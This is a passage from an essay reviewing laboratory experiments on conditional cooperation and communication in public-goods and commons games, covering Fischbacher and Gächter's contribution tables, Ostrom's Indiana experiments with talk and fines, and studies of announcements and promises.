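Someone who follows this line gives about one token plus 42.5% of what the others give. If everyone does so, the only level that can last is 1.7 tokens out of 20. In the ten rounds, students were more generous than their tables. Their contributions depended partly on the table entry for what they expected and partly on the expectation itself:

$$g_t = 0.242\,T(b_t) + 0.666\,b_t - 0.473.$$

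Putting the average table into this equation gives roughly $g_t = 0.77\,b_t - 0.24$, which is a much smaller discount but still a discount.

The next table tracks a group of identical players who each start by giving 8 tokens. In the second column, they follow the average table and expect each round to be like the last. In the other two columns, they follow the estimated equations. Their opening expectation is 10.7 tokens because the equation produces a contribution of 8 at that value.

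| Round | Gives, by the average table alone | Expects, by the estimated equations | Gives, by the estimated equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Contributions in the last column fall by about 0.6 tokens a round, close to the decline that Fischbacher and Gächter observed. Contributions in the second column fall much too fast, because real players update their expectations slowly and contribute more than their tables specify.

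A modest discount is enough to drain the pool here, even though nobody in this group is a free rider. In the earlier calculation with two exact matchers, it took a free rider to do that. Fischbacher and Gächter's simulations led to the same conclusion. When they replaced the students with perfect matchers, contributions stayed at their starting level. When they gave everyone the same average table, contributions fell about as fast as they did with the real mixture of types, except towards the end, when they levelled off among the identical players but kept falling in the real mixture.

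In the final rounds, nearly everyone contributes like a free rider, although fewer than a quarter of the students had filled in their contribution tables as a free rider would. An observer who watches only those rounds will therefore overestimate the number of selfish people.

### Giving and taking

In *Reciprocity and the Tragedies of Maintaining and Providing the Commons*, Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2017) tested whether people match others' restraint as readily as they match others' giving, using 704 students in Nottingham. In the giving version, each member of a group of four had 20 tokens to contribute to a shared account. In the taking version, the account started with 80 tokens and each member could withdraw up to 20. A token in the account paid 0.4 to every member in both versions, so the incentives were identical. Each student saw only one version and began by filling in the table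 for it.

| Experiment | Students | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues, giving | 44 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter, giving | 140 | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Gächter and colleagues (2017), giving | 356 | 64% | 17% | 19% |
| Gächter and colleagues (2017), taking | 348 | 42% | 28% | 30% |

In the taking version, most people were not conditional cooperators. If groups of four form at random, the shares of conditional cooperators in the two versions imply that all four members are conditional cooperators in 17% of giving groups but only 3% of taking groups.

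The students then played in one of three ways. Some made a single decision, which left 32.6 of a possible 80 tokens in the shared account in the giving version and 23.8 in the taking version. Others played 27 rounds in groups that changed every time, without knowing how many rounds there would be. The taking groups started out cooperating less, but cooperation then collapsed almost completely in both versions.

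The remaining students played 27 rounds in fixed groups, the setup that most resembles a community with its own forest or fishing ground. Giving groups averaged 16.9 tokens in the account, about twice as many as groups whose members kept changing. Taking groups averaged 10.6, against 7.0 in changing groups, a difference that could be due to chance. People in fixed groups had a reason to cooperate in the hope that others would cooperate later, and this seems to have encouraged giving much more than restraint.

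The difference in types is better established than the difference in how much is left in the account. Gächter and colleagues used their students' tables and expectations to simulate 1,000 experiments with 60 people in each version. Cooperation was lower in the taking version in 70% of them, and the median gap was 11%. Experiments of this size would therefore find the opposite fairly often. Results from the ten earlier studies that Gächter and colleagues list are mixed: four found more cooperation in giving games, one found less, and five found no significant difference.

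*Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* compared giving and taking decisions under time limits and also found stark differences between them. For problems such as excessive energy use, it recommends getting people to deliberate, because selfish impulses are the threat when a resource already exists. If that is right, a round of announcements might help a little just by making people think before they take.

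It makes sense to lower estimates of conditional cooperation from public-goods experiments when applying them to a commons, because fewer people will respond to news that others are holding back, and more will take the maximum whatever they hear.

### Cooperating with computers

All of this assumes that people who fill in a rising table understand the game and want to match the others. A player who wrongly thinks that matching earns her the most money would fill in the same table.

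Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people play a public-goods game with computers. A computer gains nothing from a contribution, so a player who understands the game and cares about fairness to other people has no reason to give. But players fell into the same types as they do when playing with humans. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more, and players could pass the standard control questions without understanding the game.

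In a larger follow-up, 845 people filled in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. Only 7% matched humans and gave computers nothing, the pattern expected from a clean measure of conditional cooperation. 83% gave something to the computers, and the average contribution to computers was 89% of the average to humans.

The same critics argue instead that contributions decline because people start out unsure which choices earn the most, notice that giving costs them money, and gradually stop. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared the two explanations using 237 published games. Contributions fell faster in games where a player's own contribution had more effect on her earnings, as one would expect if people learn from their earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning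 is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, then varied separately whether players could see their own earnings and whether they could see what others gave. Contributions fell most when players could see their own earnings, whether or not they could also see what others gave. More than half of the participants said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

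Some older evidence seems to count against learning. Fischbacher and Gächter recall that the economist James Andreoni restarted a game after cooperation had declined and found that cooperation recovered, which shouldn't happen if players had learned that giving doesn't pay. *Investigating the Restart Effect in Social Dilemmas* instead attributes the recovery to self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

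Defenders of conditional cooperation have tried to remove the confusion and see whether people still match what others give. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants which choices would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. If confusion explained the usual pattern, these participants should have given less. The study found no significant effect on contribution tables, contributions in repeated play or expectations. I would expect this reply to trouble a critic most, though a null result can also mean that participants didn't absorb what they read.

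In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave people extra training and required them to pass a quiz before continuing. Only 2.5% to 4% then failed a question about how to maximise their income. The trained players gave more to humans than to computers, and the mix of player types also differed between the two.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) were unconvinced, as they explained in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*. Burton-Chellew's team had asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most in a given round depends on what the others contribute. The right answer is no, but 74% of the trained participants in one of Wang's experiments got it wrong. Strømland and colleagues suspect that some people think their own choice can influence the others within the same round. They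 also point to an experiment by Fosgaard and colleagues in which about 40% of the 2,042 participants failed a comprehension question after passing a quiz. Wang, Li and colleagues answered in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

Learning alone also seems unable to produce the whole pattern. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) compared the standard game with a version that gave players only limited information. Simple learning could not generate the changes in contributions that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators. Baader and colleagues had people play 64 different dilemmas and estimated each person's motives separately from random error. Most people put a significantly positive weight on the other player's earnings.

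The critics have made it hard to assume that everyone whose contribution table rises with others' giving wants to reciprocate. The share who do is probably well below one half in giving games and lower still in taking games. The 7% figure is likely too low, because it excludes anyone who matches humans out of fairness and also matches computers out of habit. Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may be the main reason people give to computers at all. Both sides agree that many people give more when others give more, and that cooperation declines without further support. Behaviour also still differs between giving and taking games, although part of the gap could come from people understanding one version better than the other.

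### What a believed statement could do

If people take less when they expect others to take less, an announcement that changes their expectations should change what they take. The table is the best evidence from giving games that expectations affect behavior, because it varies only the others' contributions. Expectations in ordinary rounds are weaker evidence, because someone who already plans to be generous may assume that others will be too, which would make expectations seem to have more influence than they do.

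Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates give a rough idea of the size of the effect. If an announcement convinced all players that the others would give all 20 tokens, each would give 9.5 according to the average table and 15.1 according to the equation from the ten rounds, compared with 8 in the group without an announcement.

However, the players expected 20 tokens and now see 15.1. In round two, they expect 17.8 and give 13.4, and by round ten they give only 5.1. That is nearly double the 2.7 tokens the other group gives in round ten, but expectations shrink by about 11% a round in both groups. A single announcement, even one that everybody believes, raises initial cooperation but does not remove the cause of its decline.

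The calculation also overstates the likely effect of talk. A row in the table shows what the others have contributed, whereas an announcement only states what they say they will do. A player who half believes an announcement should respond about half as much. In a taking game, fewer players would respond at all. Confused players might also respond if they think matching earns them more money, but they would stop as they learned that it doesn't.

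To sustain restraint over many rounds, communication would therefore have to do more than raise expectations once. It could make people match each other's restraint more closely, perhaps because they dislike breaking an agreement they helped make. It could also let a group restore its expectations after a bad round, as long as people still believe what they hear.

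## Laboratory commons with open discussion

The people who filled in those contribution tables could not speak to one another. In the late 1980s Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, all at Indiana University, began to study a game with a rival resource, and then they let the players talk. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), they compared talk alone, fines alone, and talk followed by fines. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim in *Leviathan* that covenants without the sword are only words.

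### Eight players and two markets

Each round, eight players receive 10 tokens apiece in one version of the game and 25 in another. They divide their tokens between two markets. The first pays 5 cents a token whatever anybody else does, like a wage. The second is the common-pool resource. If the group puts $X$ tokens into it, it returns $23X - 0.25X^2$ cents, which the players split in proportion to the tokens they put in. A player who has $e$ tokens and puts $x_i$ of them into the shared market therefore earns

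$$\pi_i = 5\,(e - x_i) + \frac{x_i}{X}\left(23X - 0.25X^2\right) = 5e + x_i\left(18 - \frac{X}{4}\right).$$

In the form on the right, a token in the shared market earns its owner 18 cents more than the wage, minus 0.25 cents for every token the group has put there. Ostrom (1999) prints the 0.25 as 25, an error that would make the market lose money from the first token. Buckley, Mestelman and colleagues (2014), in *Appropriation from a Common Pool Resource*, give the correct figure.

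The group's net yield, which is what it earns from the shared market beyond the wage, is $X(18 - X/4)$. It peaks at 324 cents, when the group puts in 36 tokens. Selfish players put in more. One more token earns its owner $18 - X/4$ beyond the wage, but it lowers the return on every token already in the market by a quarter of a cent. She counts only the loss on her own $x_i$ tokens, so she keeps adding tokens until $18 - X/4 = x_i/4$. If all eight players reason this way, each puts in 8 tokens and the group loses most of the 324 cents.

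| Each player puts in | Group total | Net yield | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 320 cents | 99% |
| 4.5 | 36 | 324 cents | 100% |
| 5 | 40 | 320 cents | 99% |
| 7 | 56 | 224 cents | 69% |
| 8 (equilibrium) | 64 | 128 cents | 40% |
| 9 | 72 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 80 | −160 cents | −49% |

In this game, as in a fishery but not in the 60-token pool, a player gains more from putting in an extra token when the others hold back, so an agreement is hardest to keep when everybody else is keeping it. Suppose a player puts in 5 tokens instead of 4. The extra token earns her 1.75 cents if the other seven put in 8 each, and 8.75 cents, five times as much, if they put in 4 each.

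The total investment that is best for the group and the equilibrium are the same whether players have 10 tokens or 25, but with 25 a few players can do much more harm. With 10 tokens each, players have to invest an average of 9 before the shared market stops paying more than the wage, while with 25 each, it takes only three players investing everything. Ostrom compares players with 10 tokens to farmers who cut trees with handsaws, and players with 25 to farmers who own chainsaws.

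A cheat with 25 tokens also gains more relative to what she risks. Suppose the group has agreed on 4 tokens each. A player with 10 tokens does best to put them all in, which earns her an extra 45 cents that round. A player with 25 does best to put in 22, for an extra 81 cents. If the agreement then collapses into the equilibrium, she loses 24 cents a round in either version. One round of cheating therefore covers the cost of about two rounds of collapse in the small version and more than three in the large one. (The experimenters halved all payments in the 25-token version, which leaves this ratio unchanged.)

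### What groups earned with and without talk

Groups that did not communicate overused the shared market. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, reports that their average net yield was 34% of the maximum when players had 10 tokens and 21% when they had 25. Hardly any players used the equilibrium strategy of investing 8 tokens. Many said afterwards that they invested more when the previous round had paid over 5 cents a token and less when it had paid under that, so use of the resource repeatedly rose and fell.

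Groups with repeated discussion also began with ten silent rounds. Then, before each remaining round, the players left their terminals, sat in a circle and talked. They made their choices in private and afterwards saw only the group's total, so they could tell that somebody had broken an agreement but not who. Because the silent groups also saw their totals, comparing the two conditions separates the effect of talk from the effect of a record of the group's past behaviour, though not from that of a record of each player's behaviour.

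When each player had 10 tokens, groups that talked before every round earned 99% of the maximum. Only 19 of 368 decisions (5%) were to put in more than agreed. With 25 tokens, talk still helped a great deal, but groups fell further short of the maximum. The next table gives Ostrom's figures for the 25-token version. The bottom row comes from Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*.

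| What the players could do (25 tokens each) | Net yield | Net yield after paying for fines | Decisions that broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% | no agreement |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Fine one another, no talk | 37% | 9% | no agreement |
| Talk once, then fine | 85% | 67% | not given |
| Talk, then vote for fines | 93% | 90% | 4% |
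| Talk, but adopt no fines | 56% | 56% | 42% |

Ostrom's accounts don't fully agree. In 1998 she gave 62% for repeated talk with 25 tokens, against a silent baseline slightly below zero. The improvement is large on either set of figures, but it rests on few groups. According to Buckley and colleagues, three groups played each silent version, four talked repeatedly with 10 tokens, and six did so with 25. The 99% figure therefore describes 32 people. Chance differences in who took part are unlikely to explain the rise from 34%, but the exact percentages could easily have been different.

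The average of 73% also includes some very bad rounds. Ostrom (2005) reprints a comparison in which members of these groups put an average of 5.65 tokens each into the shared market, or about 45 for the group. A group that put in 45 tokens every round would have earned 94% of the maximum. To average only 73%, groups must sometimes have been far from 45, and Ostrom mentions considerable variation between them. This unevenness would do more harm to a stock that took years to recover from one such round than it did in the laboratory, where the shared market reset every round.

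### Fines with and without a discussion

Groups whose players could fine one another are a useful comparison with groups that relied on talk alone. After ten ordinary rounds, players could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. They also saw how much each player had put in, listed by computer number.

Even with this fuller record and the power to punish, silent groups did badly. They mostly fined heavy users, and fined more when it was cheap, but they fined too much. A few players who had paid fines took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on those who had put in little, guessing that these people had fined them. The fees and fines cost more than the groups gained, which left them worse off than groups that could neither talk nor fine. Groups that had a single conversation and no fines did far better, at 55% against 9% for the silent groups that could fine.

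Groups that had one conversation followed by fines earned 67% after costs, somewhat more than groups that had only the conversation. Six groups met to decide whether they wanted fines, and how large. The four that adopted fines earned 90% after costs and almost never broke their agreements, while the two that didn't broke theirs 42% of the time.

The six groups chose for themselves whether to adopt fines, so comparing them can't establish that promises need player-chosen fines to hold. People who can agree on a schedule of fines may be people who would have kept their word without one, and a group that can't agree may already distrust its members. These players had also taken part in earlier sessions of the game, unlike a group meeting for its first discussion. With the groups split four to two, nobody can tell how much the fines themselves contributed.

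### What a conversation contains besides intentions

Players who hold a discussion in a circle can do more than state their intentions. According to Ostrom, they can also work out which total earns the most, agree on what each of them will put in, and, if they meet again, scold whoever broke the agreement. Any of these might explain the results even if the announcements had little effect.

Groups usually began by working out the best total, but simply telling players the answer does not seem to be an adequate substitute for discussion. In a 1995 study described by Ostrom, the economist Rob Moir told players in a commons game which joint strategy would earn the group the most. They used less of the resource in the next round, then went back to what they had been doing. An earlier public-goods experiment by Isaac, McCue and Plott found no effect from announcing the best joint strategy.

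So ignorance of the best total was not the main obstacle. Explaining it during a conversation may still help. A player who hears seven others work out the total learns what would be good for the group, as she would from an experimenter, but she also learns that the others understand it. This matters to a conditional cooperator, who has no reason to take less if she thinks the others are still confused.

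Groups reached agreement easily when everybody had the same endowment. They needed no precise calculation, since 4 or 5 tokens each would earn 99% of the maximum. The agreement then gave them a standard for judging behaviour. In a later experiment by Janssen and others, described below, players who could both talk and punish said they punished mainly because somebody had broken the agreement. Players who could only punish gave vaguer reasons, such as that somebody was going too fast or had too many tokens.

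Players often rebuked each other, sometimes rudely. Ostrom quotes one player's complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and reports that people who had broken their promise tended to return to the agreed level after such a scolding, even though nobody knew who they were. But players in silent groups also cut back after a round of overuse, because the return had fallen. Those who broke their promise may therefore have been responding to the shame of being scolded, to the poor return, or to both.

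A single discussion raised the net yield from 21% to 55%, though players still exceeded the agreed level in one decision out of four. Further discussions, in which players could complain, reassure each other and renew the agreement, added another 18 points and halved the rate of cheating. On these figures, most of the gain in yield came from the first discussion, before there was any broken agreement to complain about.

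The psychologist Robyn Dawes and his colleagues Alphons van de Kragt and John Orbell proposed a further explanation, that discussion makes people think of themselves as a group. The Indiana experiments can't separate this explanation from the others because everyone who made an agreement had also spent time facing the other players in a circle.

Players may also have kept their agreements out of prudence. A player with 10 tokens who expects cheating to destroy the agreement loses more than she gains by cheating if two or more rounds remain, so she has reason to keep her word even if lying doesn't bother her. Strict backward induction rules this out in a game with a known end, but the model of Kreps and colleagues showed that a little doubt about the other players is enough to restore this motive. The same reasoning would explain why people broke more agreements with 25 tokens, when a player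 who cheated lost overall only if the collapse lasted more than three rounds.

Prudence probably doesn't fully explain why discussion increases cooperation, because non-binding talk does not make a purely selfish group more trusting. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), a collection of research on shared resources, presents a related puzzle. The theory that players are selfish largely predicts how they behave in silence, but it fails once they talk. This is less puzzling if many players nearly match the restraint they expect from others and mildly dislike breaking their word, since discussion gives each of them a reason to expect restraint and a promise to keep.

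The setting of a promise may matter a lot. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, most senders broke a written promise to gain 20 to 40 US cents. A player who cheated alone in the Indiana game could gain about 40 cents, yet players who had talked and faced no fines kept between 75% and 95% of their agreements, excluding the two groups that failed to adopt any. The Indiana players had agreed on the amount together, face to face, and usually had more rounds to play. Any of these factors could explain the difference.

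### After the talking stops

*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which the resource can run out, unlike in the Indiana game. Five players move figures around a 29-by-29 grid on a computer screen and collect tokens worth 2 cents each. The grid starts with 210 tokens, and new ones grow at a rate that depends on how many remain, so a group that strips the grid early has nothing left to collect. If everyone takes what they can, the group ends up with little more than the original 210. Players can collect about 665 tokens in four minutes if they let the grid fill to half, keep it there, and harvest the rest at the very end.

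The team ran 33 groups through six periods of four minutes each. Half the treatments began with three periods in which players could neither talk nor punish, and half ended with them. In the other three periods, players could exchange typed messages before each period, pay one of their own tokens to remove two of another player's, or do both.

Groups that began in silence emptied the grid within about 90 seconds and spent the rest of the period looking at a blank screen. They emptied it even faster in the second and third periods, presumably because each player now knew that the others would not hold back. This is consistent with conditional cooperation, in which players hold back only if they expect others to do the same.

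Once they could chat, the same groups harvested more slowly and earned significantly more. Their messages were mostly about when and where to harvest, and a common plan was for everyone to wait a fixed time before starting. Such a rule is easier to check than a quota because players can see whether the others' figures have started collecting. It solves an ecological problem as well as a social one, since even players willing to hold back might not have known how long to wait.

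Groups that chatted in the first three periods and then lost the chat did not earn significantly less afterwards. Groups that had been able to both chat and punish did earn significantly less, and the drop occurred in those where players had used the punishment. Janssen and his co-authors think that punishing weakened the agreements. That is plausible, but failing agreements may also have led to the punishment, because they gave players more reason to punish.

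Each treatment had only five or six groups, so a moderate decline after the chat ended could have gone unnoticed. In *Science paper* (2010), a post on his website, Janssen called the effect of cheap talk strong and long-lasting and added that the team wasn't sure of the precise reason. The lasting effect seems to conflict with the Indiana result, where groups that talked only once cheated twice as often as groups that kept talking, but several differences in design could explain this. Janssen's groups had three conversations before they lost the chat, each with a full period of practice. They could also watch one another while they harvested, whereas the Indiana players saw only a total.

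Being able to see others seems to affect cooperation in its own right. *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons* (Janssen, 2013) reports a related experiment in which information about other participants' actions affected how much people cooperated.

### Unequal players

Real resource users rarely have equal capacity to harvest. This inequality could make communication less useful, because the group must agree on what a fair reduction would be as well as how much to reduce. Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994), in *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas*, gave four players 24 tokens each and the other four 8 each. They changed the payoffs so that the group's best total investment was 56 tokens. Selfish play would earn the group only 49% of the maximum yield, and groups that could not communicate came fairly close to that.

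In some groups the experimenters handed out the large endowments of 24 tokens at random. In others the players bid for them in an auction. Both kinds of group played ten rounds in silence and ten with face-to-face discussion.

Discussion brought the total close to 56 tokens whether players had received the large endowments by chance or paid for them. When chance decided, two thirds of the choices were exactly 8 tokens, which was a small player's entire endowment. The usual agreement therefore seems to have let large and small players take the same amount, so only the large players had to hold back. When players had paid for the large endowments, choices spread out between 6 and 10 tokens, perhaps because those who had bought a bigger share felt entitled to use some of it. According to Ostrom, these groups earned very close to what groups of equal players earned when they could talk.

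So inequality on this scale did not prevent the groups from cooperating. But the conditions were fairly favourable to agreement, because everybody knew exactly how many tokens the others had, and equal use was simple and nearly optimal. If each player had put in 8 tokens, the group would have earned 98% of the maximum. Agreement is harder for users who dispute the size of one another's catch, or whose fair shares add up to more than the resource can sustain.

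### Paying to talk

Talk was free in all these experiments, but a real fishing crew loses a day's catch when it sails in for a meeting. *Communication in a Commons*, by Ostrom and Walker, reports three experiments in which a group could talk only if its members voluntarily contributed a set sum. This creates a second dilemma, since each player would like somebody else to pay for the meeting.

All three groups managed to pay for some discussion, and their use of the resource improved significantly, averaging about 80% of the maximum, compared with 34% in silence and 99% when talk was free. But groups that couldn't raise the money when they needed it had trouble agreeing on a joint plan or dealing with someone who had broken an earlier one. This fits the other evidence that later conversations mainly help groups repair agreements.

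Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014), in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, required participants to give up chances to harvest, instead of money, in order to communicate. This is closer to the position of real users, but it introduces a new temptation, because a player who keeps harvesting while others organise gains from both the extra harvest and the others' organising.

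### When some users stay outside the conversation

Ostrom's 2005 book gives the results of three variations on the 25-token game in which Schmitt, Swope and Walker let only six of the eight players talk. In the first, a computer played for the other two and picked a random number of tokens between 4 and 12 for each. In the second, the other two were people who could put in as much as they liked. In the third, they were people limited to between 4 and 12 tokens each. The six who could talk saw only the total for all eight.

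| Who could talk | Net yield before talk | Net yield with talk | Rounds with an agreement | Decisions that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight players | −2% | 73% | 95% | 13% |
| Six, with two random computers outside | −9% | 69% | 64% | 15% |
| Six, with two unrestricted people outside | −12% | 6% | 31% | 50% |
| Six, with two restricted people outside | 29% | 80% | 98% | 16% |

Two outsiders who were free to choose how many tokens they put in were enough to eliminate nearly all the benefit of discussion, mostly because they led the six insiders to put in nearly as much as they did. The outsiders put in about 10 tokens each. If the insiders had kept to 4 each, the total would have been 44 and the group would still have earned about 95% of the maximum.

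Two things probably stopped the insiders. The first was unfairness. At a total of 44, each outsider would have earned two and a half times as much from the shared market as an insider, and few conditional cooperators willingly accept that. Second, the insiders could no longer tell a cheating insider from a greedy outsider. Ostrom says this gave them a scapegoat, and half of their decisions broke whatever agreement they had made. The excuse was weaker when the outsiders could put in no more than 12 tokens, because only insiders could then have pushed the total very high.

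Each variation with human outsiders had only three groups, so the 6% could be partly due to chance. It is still the most worrying result in these experiments for anyone who hopes to protect a fishery by calling a meeting, because some fishers will always stay away.

### Chat rooms and larger groups

Typed conversation also had disappointing results in a game similar to the Indiana one. Buckley and colleagues re-examine an experiment in which twelve players, each with 28 units of effort, could use a chat room. The best total effort for the group was 156 units, and the selfish equilibrium was 288. Total effort converged on the equilibrium with or without chat.

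This result is better than it sounds, because near the equilibrium a small cut in effort recovers a lot of yield. In the Indiana game, if each player puts in 7 tokens instead of 8, the group's net yield rises from 40% to 69% of the maximum, even though its total effort is still far above the level that maximizes yield. The Indiana experiments reported yield, while the chat-room study originally reported effort. When Buckley and colleagues compared the results on the same measure, they found that the chat groups did about as well as Indiana's 25-token groups that had talked. Both fell well short of the 99% reached by the 10-token groups, the result people tend to remember.

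The chat-room study had more players than the Indiana experiments, a different payoff function and typed messages, so it can't show which of these differences made restraint harder. Rocco and Warglien tested the effect of the medium more cleanly by repeating the Indiana game with the same structure. According to Ostrom's summary, they found the usual large improvement after face-to-face talk but a smaller one when players communicated by computer.

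### The pooled estimates

Commons games are a small part of the research on communication. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 effect sizes from experiments on social dilemmas of all kinds. On average, communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, an effect larger than that of most interventions in social psychology. If cooperation is roughly normally distributed, the typical person who could communicate was more cooperative than 84% of those who could not.

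Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, and written messages raised it by 0.46. The typical player who talked face to face cooperated more than 89% of silent players did, and the typical player who wrote messages cooperated more than 68% of them did. Whether people communicated before a repeated game or during it made no statistically detectable difference. This suggests that rebuking cheats contributes less to cooperation than the Indiana experiments indicate, since players can do so only once the game has begun.

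Balliet also found a stronger effect in larger groups. This is surprising, because a larger group is more likely to contain a free rider and has to get more people to agree. Larger groups may have more to gain from discussion if their members cooperate less without it. The result comes from laboratory groups, so we can't assume it holds for a fleet of several hundred boats.

A pooled estimate of this kind measures how much more people cooperated, but not whether they cooperated enough. The six insiders in Schmitt, Swope and Walker's second variation did better when they could talk, but they still lost almost the entire yield. The estimate also averages over whole conversations, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from people saying what they would do. The gap between speech and writing is less certain still because it comes from comparing different studies, whose games, stakes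 and players may also have differed. Rocco and Warglien's experiment held the game constant and found a gap in the same direction, which makes it more likely that communication works less well when people can't see and hear each other.

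## Experiments that allow only a number, a fixed signal or a promise

In the Indiana discussions, statements of intent came mixed with calculations, arguments and scolding. Other experiments largely isolate the statements by letting players only send a number, choose one of two fixed signals, or fill in the blank in a promise. These experiments use public-goods games and prisoner's dilemmas rather than games in which players take from a shared resource. Since people seem to match others' giving more readily than others' restraint, these games offer fairly favorable conditions for announcements to work.

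### Announcements and records together

Wilson and Sell separately varied whether players in a repeated public-goods game could announce a contribution and whether they could see others' past contributions. Groups that could do both contributed less, although the combination should work best because a record lets players check who keeps their word. Wilson and Sell attributed this to distrust, which developed quickly.

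Duffy and Feltovich (2006) describe the same result differently in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*. In their summary, announcements alone and records alone each lowered contributions, while groups with both gave about as much as groups with neither. In both accounts, announcements did not raise contributions above the level in groups that had no information.

Unusually, players in that comparison group got no feedback. Conditional cooperators who never learn what the others gave have no reason to become disappointed, so their group's contributions may decline less than usual. Records could then look harmful merely because they let players discover free riding. Low announcements might also reduce contributions, by letting players learn early that others plan to give little.

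### Numbers, typed conversation and meetings

In *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002) compared three kinds of communication in one design. Students at Brown University played in fixed groups of four for ten periods. Each period, a student had 10 experimental dollars, worth 13 US cents apiece, to keep or put into a group account. The experimenters multiplied the money in the account by 1.6 and split it equally, so each member received 40 experimental cents for every dollar in it. Each student earned 16 experimental dollars a period if everyone gave everything and 10 if nobody gave anything.

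After each period, students saw what each of the others had given. But the other players' letters changed every period, so a student who saw that "B" had cheated couldn't identify that player in the next one.

Some groups met face to face once, for five minutes before the first period. Others used an anonymous chat room before periods 1, 4 and 7. In the groups that could send only numbers, each student typed a "possible" contribution before every period, saw the other three students' numbers, and could revise her own for up to 90 seconds. The numbers then disappeared from the screen, and everyone made their real decision.

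| Communication | Groups | Average given in period 1 | Average given in period 10 | Average given overall | Average earnings per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6.29 | 1.94 | 4.75 | 12.85 |
| Numbers, before every period | 11 | 6.57 | 1.95 | 4.68 | 12.89 |
| Chat room, three times | 12 | 9.33 | 5.21 | 8.14 | 14.88 |
| Face to face, once | 8 | 10.00 | 7.81 | 9.62 | 15.77 |

Groups that exchanged numbers did no better on average than silent groups, even though they communicated ten times and the face-to-face groups did so only once. Of the 32 students who had met face to face, 25 still gave everything in the last period, when they had nothing more to gain from a good reputation.

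Chat groups gave less just before each new conversation and more just after it. Average contributions rose from 7.75 in period 3 to 9.42 in period 4, and from 6.92 in period 6 to 9.00 in period 7. Bochet and colleagues suspect that some students timed their cheating so that they could repair the damage in the chat that immediately followed. One student gave nothing in the period before a chat, then begged the others to believe that it had been a typing error.

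About a quarter of the relevant chat messages discussed the best strategy, and most of the rest stated a commitment to it or tried to keep up morale. A student who could type only a number, such as 10, could do none of this. The instructions also described the numbers as possible contributions, so someone who typed 10 and gave nothing could tell herself she hadn't really lied.

The chat room led to more cooperation than most written communication. One reason may be that the students sat in the same room and could see that their partners were real people, though they could not tell which of the people there were their partners. Bochet and colleagues contrast this with a German experiment that put players in separate compartments, where those who talked over an audio link cooperated only slightly more than those who did not talk.

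### What the numbers did

Bochet and Putterman reanalysed the same data and found that the numbers were not random, contrary to standard theory. Students revised their numbers in only about a fifth of cases, but when they did, they moved towards the rest of the group. By the estimates, a student who had typed 4 while the others averaged 8 would typically change her number to about 7.

The announced numbers were also related to what students gave. A student gave about 30 cents more when she announced a dollar more than she usually did, and about 29 cents more when the others had given a dollar more in the previous period. When the others announced a dollar more for the coming period, she gave only about 12 cents more, an increase that could be due to chance. Students seem to have paid more attention to what the others had done than to what they said they would do.

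The averages also do not show how much groups differed. Relative to the average, contributions varied more between groups that exchanged numbers than between silent groups in eight of the ten periods. The three most generous groups that exchanged numbers gave more than the three most generous silent groups in nine periods, and the three least generous gave less than the three least generous silent groups in nine. This pattern comes from 11 groups with numbers and 12 without, and Bochet and Putterman could not test it formally because a group's behaviour in one period affects its behaviour in the next.

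If announcements help sincere groups and hurt groups that contain a liar, they should widen the spread between groups. To check this, Bochet and Putterman measured how far contributions fell short of announcements in the first four periods. For each dollar of this early gap, a group's average contribution in periods 5 to 9 was 95 cents lower. By this estimate, a group with no gap would later contribute 6.7 dollars on average, and a group that over-announced by 3 dollars would contribute 3.8.

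The 95-cent estimate does not isolate the harm from lying. It pools 22 groups, and in half of them students could pay to punish each other. Punishment raised contributions and gave students a reason to be honest, so it could produce part of the link. A large early gap also usually means low early contributions, which would discourage conditional cooperators even if nobody had announced anything. Isolating the harm from lying would require comparing groups that gave the same amounts early on but had announced different ones.

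### Adding a promise

If exchanging numbers fails because it commits nobody to anything, a promise might work better. Bochet and Putterman tested this by adding a step after the exchange of numbers. Each student could either fill in an amount in the statement "I promise to contribute __ to the group account this period" or state that she did not wish to make a promise. The others then saw her choice.

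The experimenters told students in the instructions that the computer would not stop them from giving a different amount than they had promised. Without this explanation, students might have kept their promises because they thought the rules required it. Students chuckled or raised their eyebrows at this point in every session, and Bochet and Putterman worry that the explanation sounded like permission to lie.

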